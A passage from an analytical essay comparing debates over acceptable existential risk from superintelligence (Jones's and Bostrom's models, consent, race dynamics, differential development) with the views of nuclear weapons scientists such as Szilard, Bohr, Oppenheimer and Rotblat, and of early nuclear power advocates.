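Jones then supposes that AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100. With growth at 10%, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% if γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% if γ is 3. The increase is so large because longer lives add more years, whereas extra money can only improve each year up to a limit. Even with no extra growth, halving the death rate would make the future in his model worth a third more, so the acceptable risk would be 25%.

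The argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) depends almost entirely on longer lives. Nick Bostrom helped make existential risk an academic subject, but here he counts only the interests of people already alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. That is 35 times as much life, so g is 34 and the threshold is 34/35, or 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the threshold would still be a third. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because 170,000 people die every day without it.

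A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety research reduces that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year takes the risk from 20% to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. But with 40 years of life left on average, about 2.5% of people die each year, and four in five of them would have survived a launch, so waiting also costs about two points. The gain barely covers the cost, and the best delay is only eight months. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* repeat this calculation for many combinations of risk and safety progress, including these:

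| Yearly cut in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

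Long delays make sense only if safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If it achieves nothing, people die during the delay and the technology gets no safer. If it moves very fast, it soon finishes, so a short delay is enough.

Bostrom tests several other assumptions. If people value each year 3% less than the year before, and safety research makes no progress, the best choice at 50% risk changes from launching now to never launching. He also assumes that each extra year of life adds somewhat less value than the last, using a γ of 0.26 from health economics. This adjustment is mild because, ignoring discounting, someone with that preference would still accept a risk of death above 90% for 1,400 years of life, though she would refuse a coin flip between doubling her remaining life and dying at once. Jones's much larger values of γ apply to consumption, so the two papers disagree less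 than they seem to. Both find that people should take large risks for much longer lives, and Jones finds that they should take only small ones for higher consumption.

Bostrom's most detailed models allow safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. He assumes that this research might then cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for a few months, and more slowly afterwards. In one scenario, the system is five years away, the risk starts at 50%, and research before completion cuts it by 5% a year. The best pause after completion is 1.3 years. If people could also choose how quickly to finish the system, the best plan would be to finish it immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before the original completion date. Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Someone who follows it can consistently want both faster development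 and a pause before release, because these apply to different stages. The advice depends heavily on the assumed burst of safety progress, which is untested because no one has yet had such a system to study.

### The people who don't exist yet

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* surprised people who knew his earlier work, which had put enormous weight on future generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the conclusion accelerationist and complains that Bostrom can always disown it by saying he was only following one moral perspective. Bostrom does say something similar in the comments on the paper, where he writes that he would not argue that this perspective is correct, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. The paper also says that its analysis doesn't imply any particular policy. Readers can easily miss this. Clark (2026), in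 *Import AI 445*, headed his summary of the paper "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

One commenter pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might exist in the distant future, so counting only the living is closer to what they do. The commenter agreed that people care less about the future but denied that they are indifferent to extinction. If everyone alive became infertile and lived happily to the end, any politician would call it a catastrophe, yet it would count as no loss in Bostrom's calculation. That seems right, and it means his thresholds are too high for anyone who cares at all whether humanity continues. Jones's model has a similar gap, because it treats a 10% chance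 of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He admits that many people see a difference, and that accounting for it could lower his thresholds.

Concern for future generations supports delaying AI much more strongly than never building it. In the four-option example, a delay reduced the world's value by 2%. If the future lasts for millions of years, a delay of a few years loses almost none of its value, while cutting the risk from 15% to 5% saves a tenth of it in expectation. But never building AI also has risks. If humanity without AI had a 20% chance of dying out from engineered plagues or nuclear war, and AI would remove those dangers, then even someone who cared only about survival should accept a 15% risk from AI. She would still prefer to wait until that risk fell to 5%, provided the other dangers didn't grow much in the meantime.

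In Jones's model, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk for infinite wealth from 7% to 3% (with γ at 2), as we'd expect. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. This is largely because he keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and the additional people count as a benefit in his model. In another of his examples, the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long. Even then, someone who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a risk of up to 50%. So anyone who argues against AI on behalf of future generations also has to say whether a larger future population counts as a benefit.

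### Who agreed to the risk?

Some people would reject the calculation, because the person who takes the risk isn't the only one who would die. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save the family in the back five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing them. The offer is reckless, but the driver at least asks the family first. Häggström complains that AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

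Bostrom's comparison with surgery is vulnerable to this objection, since surgeons need the patient's permission. When a commenter on the paper pointed this out, Bostrom replied that one can work out what would serve people's interests without settling who should decide. But the people affected have different interests. On Bostrom's account, people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want superintelligence soon than people who are young and comfortable. Jones likewise expects the poor to accept more risk than the rich. So no single threshold for acceptable risk would serve everyone, even if they agreed on every fact.

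Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would block nearly every large project, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Supporters of AI can answer that a delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it, including everyone who dies while waiting for a cure. This is a good answer for people who think allowing a death is as bad as causing one. But most people don't think so, and they can reasonably demand more justification from a company that creates a danger than from a voter who postpones a benefit.

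The need for consent limits what a person may do, but she can still believe that a technology is worth its risks. She could expect AI to be worth a 5% risk of killing everyone, hope that the world agrees to build it, and refuse to work on it until then. She would support AI in the sense that she expects a net benefit and perhaps approves of developing it if the world agrees.

### Numbers nobody knows

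Jones advises using AI if the annual risk is 1% but never starting if it is 2%, and nobody can measure the risk that precisely. Häggström says there are no reliable risk estimates for new AI models, and thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release one.

People can also go wrong by applying a threshold to one release at a time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI, which he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström points out that if each new model carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after a few dozen releases (35, to be exact). Aaronson's 2% was for AI development as a whole, so a company that used it as the limit for each product would be misapplying it.

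We can still compare some options without knowing how large the risk is. In the four-option example, waiting loses 2% of the world's value, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about two percentage points, whether the risk starts at 5% or at 50%. But we need to know how much waiting would reduce the risk, which is also uncertain. Jones left safety work out of his models and noted that it might justify waiting. Tom Houlden added it in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024). After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found that pausing was the best choice in some cases. Uncertainty about the numbers doesn't favour either side by default, but it weakens any claim that the calculation proves we must build now or must never build.

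### "Someone else will build it"

In the four-option example, joining a race was better than leaving the technology to a careless rival. The physicist Leo Szilard reasoned this way about Germany and the atomic bomb, and some AI developers reason this way about each other. Critics say the argument can justify anything, since arms dealers and slave traders could also point to competitors. Critics also say that people who act on the argument can create the race they fear.

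The argument is valid only if the rival really intends to build the technology and is able to, if joining makes the rival less likely to get there first, and if the person who joins stays more careful than the rival while hurrying to win. Even if she stays more careful, joining can increase the overall risk. Suppose that racing raises the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 25% if she wins and from 30% to 40% if the rival wins, and that each has an even chance of winning. The average risk is then 32.5%, compared with 30% if she had stayed out.

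Each competitor may also believe that it is the careful one. If both have the values in the table, each would prefer to wait as long as the other waits, because building later is worth 1.16 and building now only 1.06. They race because neither trusts the other to hold back, so they need a way to check that the other is waiting. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors verifying that their biggest data centres were idle. But if one side cares mainly about winning, it will be tempted to cheat, and an agreement would need enforcement as well as inspection.

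A developer in the lead can slow down without an agreement by using some of its lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom considers this relatively attractive because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up, though he says that leads were only a few months at the time of writing. He is more worried about broader pauses, which could push the work into secret military programmes or to less careful countries, or could become permanent bans. These dangers are serious, but they are predictions about what other people would do, and they need as much evidence as the claim that someone else will build the technology.

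The race argument doesn't justify everything. Someone who relies on it should be able to name the rival, explain how joining the race reduces the danger, and say what would make her stop. She should also want an agreement to slow down, since she herself considers racing second-best. If she opposes every such agreement, it is hard to believe that the rival is her real reason for building.

### Changing the order instead of the speed

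People who want the benefits of a technology and fear its dangers can favour developing some technologies faster than others. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, particularly those that protect people from other technologies. Buterin's d/acc applies the same idea. The order in which inventions arrive can matter more than how fast they arrive. A world that gets good air filters and quick vaccines before anyone can engineer a plague is safer than one that gets them afterwards.

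In the four-option example, suppose protective work could reduce the risk of building now from 15% to 10%. That would raise the value of building now from 1.06 to 1.13. An engineer who can't persuade her company to wait could do this protective work, acting on both her support for the technology and her concern about its risks. On a larger scale, Jones argued in 2016 that as societies get richer, they may do best to slow their growth or redirect innovation towards technologies that save lives.

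In Bostrom's timing models, waiting is harmful mainly because people die in the meantime, so longer lives would remove much of the case for hurrying. In one scenario where the finished system starts with an 80% risk, the best pause is about 6 years at today's death rates and 18 years if medicine has already raised everyone's life expectancy to 1,400 years. Someone who wants a long delay therefore has a reason to fund anti-ageing research that doesn't depend on superintelligence.

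Protective work can still backfire. A technique that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, which may attract money for building stronger ones. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, adds that people who care only about their own survival should accept more risk than would be good for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer. Suppose a selfish developer would launch at any risk below 60%, and his system currently has a 70% chance of killing everyone. A technique that reduces this to 50% would lead him to launch, exposing the world to a danger it would otherwise have avoided.

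## Nuclear weapons: scientists who built or urged the bomb and warned against it

The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb did so because they feared such a weapon from the start. They thought Germany might build one first, so they wanted America to hurry. This is another example of the race argument.

Some of the scientists also feared that if they succeeded, other countries would learn to make bombs too, and the next war might destroy cities on every side. This fear was harder to reconcile with the work, because every advance brought the danger closer. While Germany was still fighting, a scientist could consider this a smaller danger than a German bomb. But Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, and anyone who kept working on the bomb after that needed another reason.

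### Szilard and Einstein

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction years before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. By December 1938 he had given up and asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. A few weeks later he learned that Otto Hahn had split uranium in Germany and took the request back.

Szilard wanted physicists outside Germany to keep their results secret. Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" because he thought a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, which he put at 10%. As Szilard later told the story, their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

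In March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn showed that uranium releases neutrons when it splits, which made a chain reaction seem much more likely. Szilard spent the next few months arguing unsuccessfully for secrecy and looking for money to speed up the experiments. He cared mainly about who built the bomb first, and wanted to slow the Germans down while speeding up the Americans.

That summer he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August. As reprinted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Turn Back the Clock*, the letter begins with the hope that uranium could soon become an important source of energy. It then warns, in a passage the Carnegie Endowment (2005) also quotes, that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

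Einstein never worked on the bomb. The government refused him a security clearance in 1940 because of his pacifist beliefs, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. He later said he would have done nothing to help if he had known that the Germans would fail. That remark expresses regret about a mistaken forecast, but it leaves open whether he thought he had been wrong to sign the letter to Roosevelt, given what he knew in 1939.

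Szilard kept pressing for speed. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944), he prepared his complaints for Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research. He wrote that officials had wasted years by keeping scientists from talking to each other, and that the country had presumably lost its early lead. He also defended choosing a water-cooled reactor to make plutonium, although nobody could make that design safe to operate. The scientists had thought it worthwhile "to sacrifice operational safety for speed", and he objected that the builders had then lost time trying to make it safe anyway. This is the strongest of the four kinds of support, because he wanted the bomb sooner and would accept extra danger to get it.

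In July 1945, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory asked President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) explained that the signers had worked on the bomb because they feared a German one, and that Germany's defeat had ended this danger. It warned that the first country to use the bomb might open the door to "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale".

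Szilard expected the petition to fail. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) urged colleagues at other laboratories to go on record however small the chance of influencing anyone. He pointed out that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for staying silent, even though speaking out was far riskier for those Germans. Robert Oppenheimer stopped the petition at Los Alamos, the laboratory he directed, where scientists designed the bombs. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, held it until August, and Truman never saw it, according to the Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition*. Officials also sorted the signers into lists of "Important" and "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that they used these lists to retaliate.

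Szilard both supported and feared the bomb, but his case only partly shows someone doing both at the same time. He demanded speed in 1944 and restraint in 1945, after the facts had changed. Still, the 1945 petition was not a complete reversal. He and the other signers feared what using the bomb would start, but they accepted that atomic attacks "may very well be an effective method of warfare" and allowed for them if Japan rejected fair terms.

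After the war, Szilard joined scores of Chicago colleagues in lobbying politicians and lecturing the public about nuclear dangers. He also looked for a proper way to send a letter to Stalin. In The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, the political scientist John Mark Hansen credits the scientists with helping to win civilian control of nuclear research and, later, test bans and arms-control agreements.

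### The Franck Report and the reply to it

A month before the petition, seven Chicago scientists, including Szilard, sent the government a much longer argument. Their chairman was James Franck, a German refugee who had served in the unit that introduced chlorine gas in the First World War and had come to regret it. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) also named fear of Germany as the "main motivation" for the work, but the scientists were now worried about an arms race.

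They considered how America could stay safe without an international agreement. Secrecy would fail because foreign scientists knew the basic physics, and the Russians could catch up in a few years. America couldn't buy up the world's uranium, since a country as big as Russia almost certainly had some. Building more bombs than anyone else wouldn't help either, because an enemy could hide bombs in American cities and explode them all at once. They calculated that ten tons of atomic explosives could destroy the industry and most of the people in an area of 500 square miles. The only other protection they could think of was to scatter the big cities and their factories across the country.

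They therefore recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. America could still use it against Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved. They thought a surprise attack would make it very hard to persuade other countries that America wanted to abolish such weapons.

Some readers thought an agreement was hopeless. To them, they argued that if a race was coming anyway, America should keep the bomb hidden to delay the start, and use the extra years to extend its lead. Fearing an arms race is consistent with wanting to be well ahead in one, but the argument shows how easily people trying to prevent a race can end up trying to win it.

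The same seven men hoped that the bomb factories would one day produce electricity and radioactive materials for peaceful use. They saw that this hope could conflict with their fear. The simplest control was to ration uranium ore, but that would also rule out nuclear power. The alternative was to let countries mine freely but track every pound of uranium, which would require more trust. They asked for as much freedom for peaceful work as the safety of the world allowed.

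The committee's attitude to the bomb itself is better evidence, since power stations are a different technology. Its members had helped build the bomb, wanted the country to go on developing it in some circumstances, and feared it would destroy their own cities. All of this appears in a single document from June 1945, written before anyone had tested a bomb.

The government's Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb, had already concluded on 1 June that America should use it as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The committee then asked its scientific panel of Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Fermi whether a demonstration could work.

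Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) answered on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*. They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They advised telling not only Britain but also Russia, France and China about the bomb before it was used, and asking how all of them could cooperate. They reported that their colleagues disagreed. Some wanted a demonstration because they hoped to outlaw the weapon. Others, who cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon, thought that using it would save American lives and improve the chances of peace. The panel felt closer to this second group.

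Both groups feared the next war but disagreed about whether bombing Japan would make it less likely. In *Not just Oppenheimer* (2024), the physicist Frank von Hippel argues that the Interim Committee was wrong to consider only what would make Japan surrender and ignore what the Soviet Union would learn from a surprise attack. After Hiroshima, Stalin gave his bomb programme the kind of priority that America had given its own when it feared Germany. But he had started the programme in 1943, so a demonstration in the desert might not have prevented the arms race either.

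Two months later, after both bombs had fallen, the same four men wrote to the Secretary of War (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945, *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee*). They expected much more powerful weapons and thought a hydrogen bomb looked quite feasible. They knew of no defence against atomic weapons and did not expect one. They could not promise that America's lead, even if it lasted, would protect the country from "the most terrible destruction". They concluded that the country could be safe only if future wars became impossible, and urged the government to put this aim first.

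This letter suggests that the panel's members had misgivings about the bomb even though they supported it. But they gave their strongest warning after the decision they could have influenced had been made.

### Bohr's open world

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had worked out much of the theory of fission, is the clearest example of someone who supported the project while fearing its result. He escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, learned about the bomb in England and went to Los Alamos to help. He warned of the dangers in the spring and summer of 1944, when the work was far from finished.

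In *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, Bohr (1944) praised the "courage and foresight" behind the project and described a visit to its laboratories and factories as unforgettable. He thought Britain and America's lead held great promise. But he also drew Churchill's attention to a possible "competition about the formidable weapon", pointing out that the project had taken less effort than anyone expected. Other countries might therefore find it easier to copy than the statesmen supposed.

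Bohr gave his full argument to Roosevelt in July 1944 and repeated it in public six years later in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950), which quotes the earlier memorandum at length. Bohr argued that America's advantage would be temporary and that, without an agreement, it might bring "a perpetual menace to human security". Ordinary controls would not be enough, because countries could prepare in secret. They would have to open their laboratories, factories and even military preparations to each other, and they would agree to this only if they all got a guarantee of security in return.

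Niels Bohr thought the danger of the bomb might persuade enemies to cooperate. He believed no country could be safe alone, which gave them a reason to cooperate that they had never had before. He wanted America and Britain to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready, since a later offer would look like a threat. He called the result of this cooperation an "open world", and he thought it would also let countries share the benefits of atomic energy.

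Bohr's hope that the bomb would force governments to think differently depended on the destructive power he feared. Oppenheimer recalled in The New York Review of Books in 1964 that Bohr's first serious question when he reached Los Alamos was "Is it really big enough?" A slightly better explosive would presumably have changed nothing, but a terrible one might change how governments thought.

Bohr's plan needed a great deal of luck. He knew that openness was out of character for Stalin's government but hoped that a generous offer might change that. Roosevelt seemed interested, but Churchill was furious and wrote that Bohr "ought to be confined", or at least warned that he was close to committing "mortal crimes". In September 1944 the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and to have Bohr watched. It is hard to accuse him of warning for show, because he warned privately, to the people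 who could act on it, and lost their trust as a result.

Oppenheimer recalled that many people at Los Alamos had misgivings, that Bohr "made the enterprise seem hopeful", and that they all wanted to believe it. A critic could say that Bohr gave them a comforting reason to carry on with work they doubted. Oppenheimer doesn't say that anyone would have left without it, but a hope that eases people's consciences deserves more scrutiny than one that makes their lives harder. Bohr tested his hope by taking it to Roosevelt and Churchill, a chance that most of the people it comforted didn't have.

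### Oppenheimer, Fermi, Rabi and the hydrogen bomb

Oppenheimer had directed the design of the bomb, advised using it and blocked Szilard's petition. Some months after Hiroshima, he told Truman, "I have blood on my hands." By 1949 he chaired the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers who advised the Atomic Energy Commission. After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August, the commission asked the committee whether America should begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "super".

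The General Advisory Committee (1949) advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, though it thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. The danger was that the explosion had no upper limit, because designers could make it bigger by adding more of the cheap hydrogen fuel. The committee expected a bomb some hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, able to devastate hundreds of square miles. It also noted that scientists couldn't study the weapon thoroughly and then decide whether to have it, because only building and exploding one would prove that it worked.

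Atomic energy had always come with the hope of peaceful benefits, but the members knew of none from the super. Its only advantage was military, and most members thought America's fission bombs could already answer a Soviet attack. The gain was therefore close to zero, so under the decision rule in the previous section, even a small risk of catastrophe would be too high. Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed a statement that the super might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce one.

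In a separate statement, Fermi and Rabi called the super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to tell the world that developing it was wrong. But their policy was more conditional than the majority's, which was for America to renounce the weapon whatever the Soviet Union did. Fermi and Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join in a pledge, and they thought existing instruments would probably detect a foreign test even without inspectors. They used the fiercest language but proposed the more cautious commitment, so we can't rank people's concern by how strongly they expressed it.

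The makers of the atomic bomb who advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 still supported work on fission weapons. Their committee wanted America to study, at high priority, how to make more material for fission bombs, and it asked for more effort on battlefield weapons. It strongly favoured "boosted" fission bombs, which use a little hydrogen to increase their power. It feared and opposed the hydrogen bomb, which it saw as a different kind of weapon.

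The committee's argument relied on a firmer boundary between boosted bombs and the super than existed. The committee recommended new reactors that could make tritium, a form of hydrogen, for the boosted bombs, but the super needed tritium as well. The majority asked the commission to make clear that the reactors were not a step towards the super. This was a statement of intent, and a later government could still have used the reactors for both weapons.

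### Bethe, who came back, and Rotblat, who left

Hans Bethe led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war. In 1950 he argued publicly against the hydrogen bomb, but he then helped develop it. He supported it only in the sense of working on it, since he had not wanted anyone to have it. The race argument could justify this, because he might have expected the weapon to exist whether or not he helped. But an expert who gave in to pressure could have acted the same way, and the sequence of events alone doesn't show why Bethe helped.

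His other views are easier to reconcile. He supported nuclear power throughout his life, and in 1995 he called on scientists everywhere to stop work on new nuclear weapons. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons are different technologies, and by then the Cold War was over.

Bethe also used his position to oppose a weapon while he was still advising the government. In the late 1960s, the United States planned to use nuclear-armed interceptors to defend itself against missiles. Bethe and the physicist Richard Garwin explained in *Scientific American* how an enemy could fool the system's radars with decoys. According to von Hippel, the article gave members of Congress an argument they could follow, just as suburban residents were objecting to nuclear warheads near their homes. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences. Other scientists had argued that missile defences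 would lead each side to build more missiles, which is an example of how protective technology may make people less safe.

Joseph Rotblat, by contrast, stopped working on the bomb. He was a Polish physicist who helped start the British bomb programme and then joined Los Alamos, out of the same fear of Germany as the other refugees. In 1944 he heard that German scientists had no serious bomb project. According to Rotblat, Groves also told a dinner party that the new purpose of the work was to "subdue" the Soviet Union. Rotblat went back to Britain. Von Hippel writes that he was the only scientist who left on moral grounds.

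Rotblat supported building the bomb only while he believed Germany was a rival in the race for it, as the race argument requires. The scientists who stayed after Germany's defeat could no longer use that argument in its original form, as the Franck committee and Szilard both admitted. But they had other reasons to stay, so Rotblat's departure doesn't show that they were insincere. The war with Japan was still going on, some of them thought the bomb would shorten it, and others wanted a say in what happened next.

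It is hard to tell whether Rotblat achieved more by leaving than Szilard did by staying, since the bomb was built without Rotblat and used despite Szilard's petition. Rotblat's later work was much more influential. He helped Bertrand Russell recruit scientists for a manifesto against nuclear war, and in 1957 he became the first secretary general of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War worked on arms control. He gave up working on weapons but not nuclear physics, and pioneered the use of radiation to treat cancer.

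### Were these scientists typical?

We know about these scientists partly because they spoke up. Thousands of people worked on the bomb, and those who felt no conflict had less reason to write petitions. One well-documented case is enough to show that someone can build a weapon and sincerely fear it, but because the known cases favor people who spoke up, we can't easily judge from them how common this was.

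The one useful poll dates from July 1945, when Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, to find out how its scientists thought America should use the bomb. Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, by his estimate about two-thirds of the academic staff he had set out to poll. Each person chose the option closest to their view from a list of five and put its number in an envelope.

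| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in whatever way would end the war fastest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
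| Demonstrate it publicly, but do not use it as a weapon | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The first three rows add up to 87%, which could be used to show that the scientists supported using the bomb. According to the Atomic Archive, officials did present the result this way. But 83% chose one of the three options with a demonstration, which could be used to show the opposite. Both sums are correct because 72% of the voters chose a demonstration first and full use if Japan still refused to surrender. Szilard's petition took a similar position, so his view was not unusual in Chicago, even though only 70 people signed the petition.

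The poll is weaker evidence about fear because it didn't collect people's reasons. Someone might have wanted a demonstration to spare Japanese civilians rather than to prevent an arms race. The question was also about how new weapons "should be used in the Japanese war" (as reprinted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists We Might Not Need to Observe*), and that wording may have put people off the last two options. "Military demonstration" could mean bombing anything from an empty harbour to a naval base.

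Chicago's scientists were also unusual in having time to think about politics, because most of the work on the bomb had moved elsewhere by 1943. At Los Alamos, scientists were racing to finish. The physicist Nina Byers, writing in the CERN Courier, finds it remarkable how few people there asked whether they should continue, even when Germany was close to defeat. Bethe testified in 1954 that he and his colleagues began to think about the moral implications only after the bombing of Japan (testimony in Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

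Many more scientists spoke up after the war. Within months, younger staff from Chicago, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and elsewhere had formed a federation to campaign on nuclear policy. They opposed a bill in Congress that Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported, because they feared it would put academic research under military secrecy. But most of these scientists came forward when the bomb was finished, the secrecy was lifting and speaking had become easier. The evidence suggests that doubts about how to use the bomb were common in Chicago, that few people at Los Alamos voiced any before Hiroshima, and that hardly anyone left the project.

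### What people remembered later

Recollections about the bomb are unreliable partly because people already knew the outcome when they gave them. For example, in one version of Einstein's famous regret he would have "done nothing for the bomb", and in another he would "have never lifted a finger". The meaning is the same in both, but the exact wording is too uncertain to support an argument.

Oppenheimer's recollections have more serious gaps. In his account of Bohr, he correctly wrote that the scientific panel had advised talking to America's allies before a firm decision to use the bomb, but he left out the panel's conclusion that there was no acceptable alternative to using it directly. This later account makes him seem more hesitant in 1945 than he was.

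He also expressed his opposition to the hydrogen bomb more cautiously in 1954 than he had in 1949. The government was then deciding whether to restore his security clearance, and a lawyer asked whether he had opposed the weapon without qualification. He answered, in an exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, that his committee had told the commission this "could not be an unqualified and permanent opposition". Yet the committee's report, which he wrote, used the word "unqualified" for the commitment that most members wanted. The statement he signed is less clear. It says that nobody should ever produce a hydrogen bomb, but then says that mankind would be better off without one "until the present climate of world opinion changes". He could defend his answer, but with his clearance at stake, he had strong reasons to soften his old view.

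Bethe remembered almost no moral discussion before Hiroshima, but Bohr had been talking to physicists at Los Alamos about the bomb's dangers since 1943. Bethe's account therefore seems to understate early doubts, whereas we usually suspect people of inventing them. He may have thought of Bohr's talks as political rather than moral, or he may have mainly remembered that the people around him were too busy to discuss such questions.

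Szilard and Bohr also had motives for what they wrote during the war. Szilard wanted more freedom for scientists when he complained about delays, and Bohr was trying to charm Churchill. Military censors blacked out a full sentence of the Franck Report and changed others. For the main cases, though, the important claims don't depend on memory. Bohr's 1944 letter, the Franck Report and the petition were all written before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the panel sent its warning within two weeks after it.

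| Scientist | What he supported | What he feared | Both at once? | What he did about the fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard | Building the bomb quickly; using it on Japan only under strict conditions | A German bomb, then an arms race | Partly: he pressed for speed until 1944 and for restraint in 1945 | Sought secrecy, organised the petition, campaigned for arms control |
| Einstein | American research on uranium | A German bomb | Yes, and the fear was his reason | Signed the 1939 letter and later regretted it |
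| Franck and his committee | Building the bomb against Germany; peaceful nuclear power | An arms race and the destruction of cities | Yes, in June 1945 | Proposed a demonstration and international control |
| Bohr | The bomb project and peaceful atomic energy | Secret competition between countries | Yes, from 1944 | Lobbied Roosevelt and Churchill, then wrote to the United Nations |
| Oppenheimer | Building and using the atomic bomb; more fission weapons | Future atomic war and the hydrogen bomb | Yes in August 1945; in 1949 his main fear was a different weapon | Urged steps to prevent war and advised against the hydrogen bomb |
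| Fermi | Building and using the atomic bomb; more fission weapons | Future atomic war and the hydrogen bomb | Yes in August 1945; in 1949 his main fear was a different weapon | Joined the panel's warning and proposed a pledge against the hydrogen bomb |
| Rabi | More fission weapons in 1949 | The hydrogen bomb | Yes, but about different weapons | Proposed the pledge with Fermi |
| Bethe | Work on both bombs; nuclear power | The hydrogen bomb and a continuing arms race | He opposed the hydrogen bomb before he worked on it | Argued in public, opposed missile defence, called for an end to weapons work |
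| Rotblat | Building the bomb while Germany might build one | A German bomb, then the bomb's new purpose | Yes, until the German threat disappeared | Left in 1944 and later organised Pugwash |

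## Nuclear power: advocates who feared accidents, waste and proliferation

Many of the bomb scientists supported one weapon and feared another, or supported a weapon only until the enemy that justified it was beaten. Advocates of nuclear power usually supported and feared the same machine, because the reactor that supplies a city with electricity also contains radioactive material that could force people to leave. They had no wartime deadline either, and a country could burn coal instead of building reactors. Anyone who promoted reactors while fearing them therefore had to think the electricity was worth the danger.

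### Weinberg's bargain

Alvin Weinberg worried about reactors he had helped design. During the war he worked on the reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, which made plutonium for bombs. In a September 1944 note, he suggested that ordinary water under pressure could cool a power reactor. Roberto and Nestor recount that the Navy put this kind of reactor into submarines and that the power industry later adopted it. The Navy had wanted a compact reactor, and Weinberg wrote in 1979 that the design's growth into huge power stations was "still a source of wonder to its original designers".

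Weinberg preferred reactors with liquid fuel, and in the late 1960s Oak Ridge ran one with uranium dissolved in molten salt. Hargraves, who campaigns for such reactors, says in *The Passion of Alvin Weinberg* that this design could not melt down because its fuel was already molten. A reactor that can't melt down must still keep a great deal of radioactive material from escaping.

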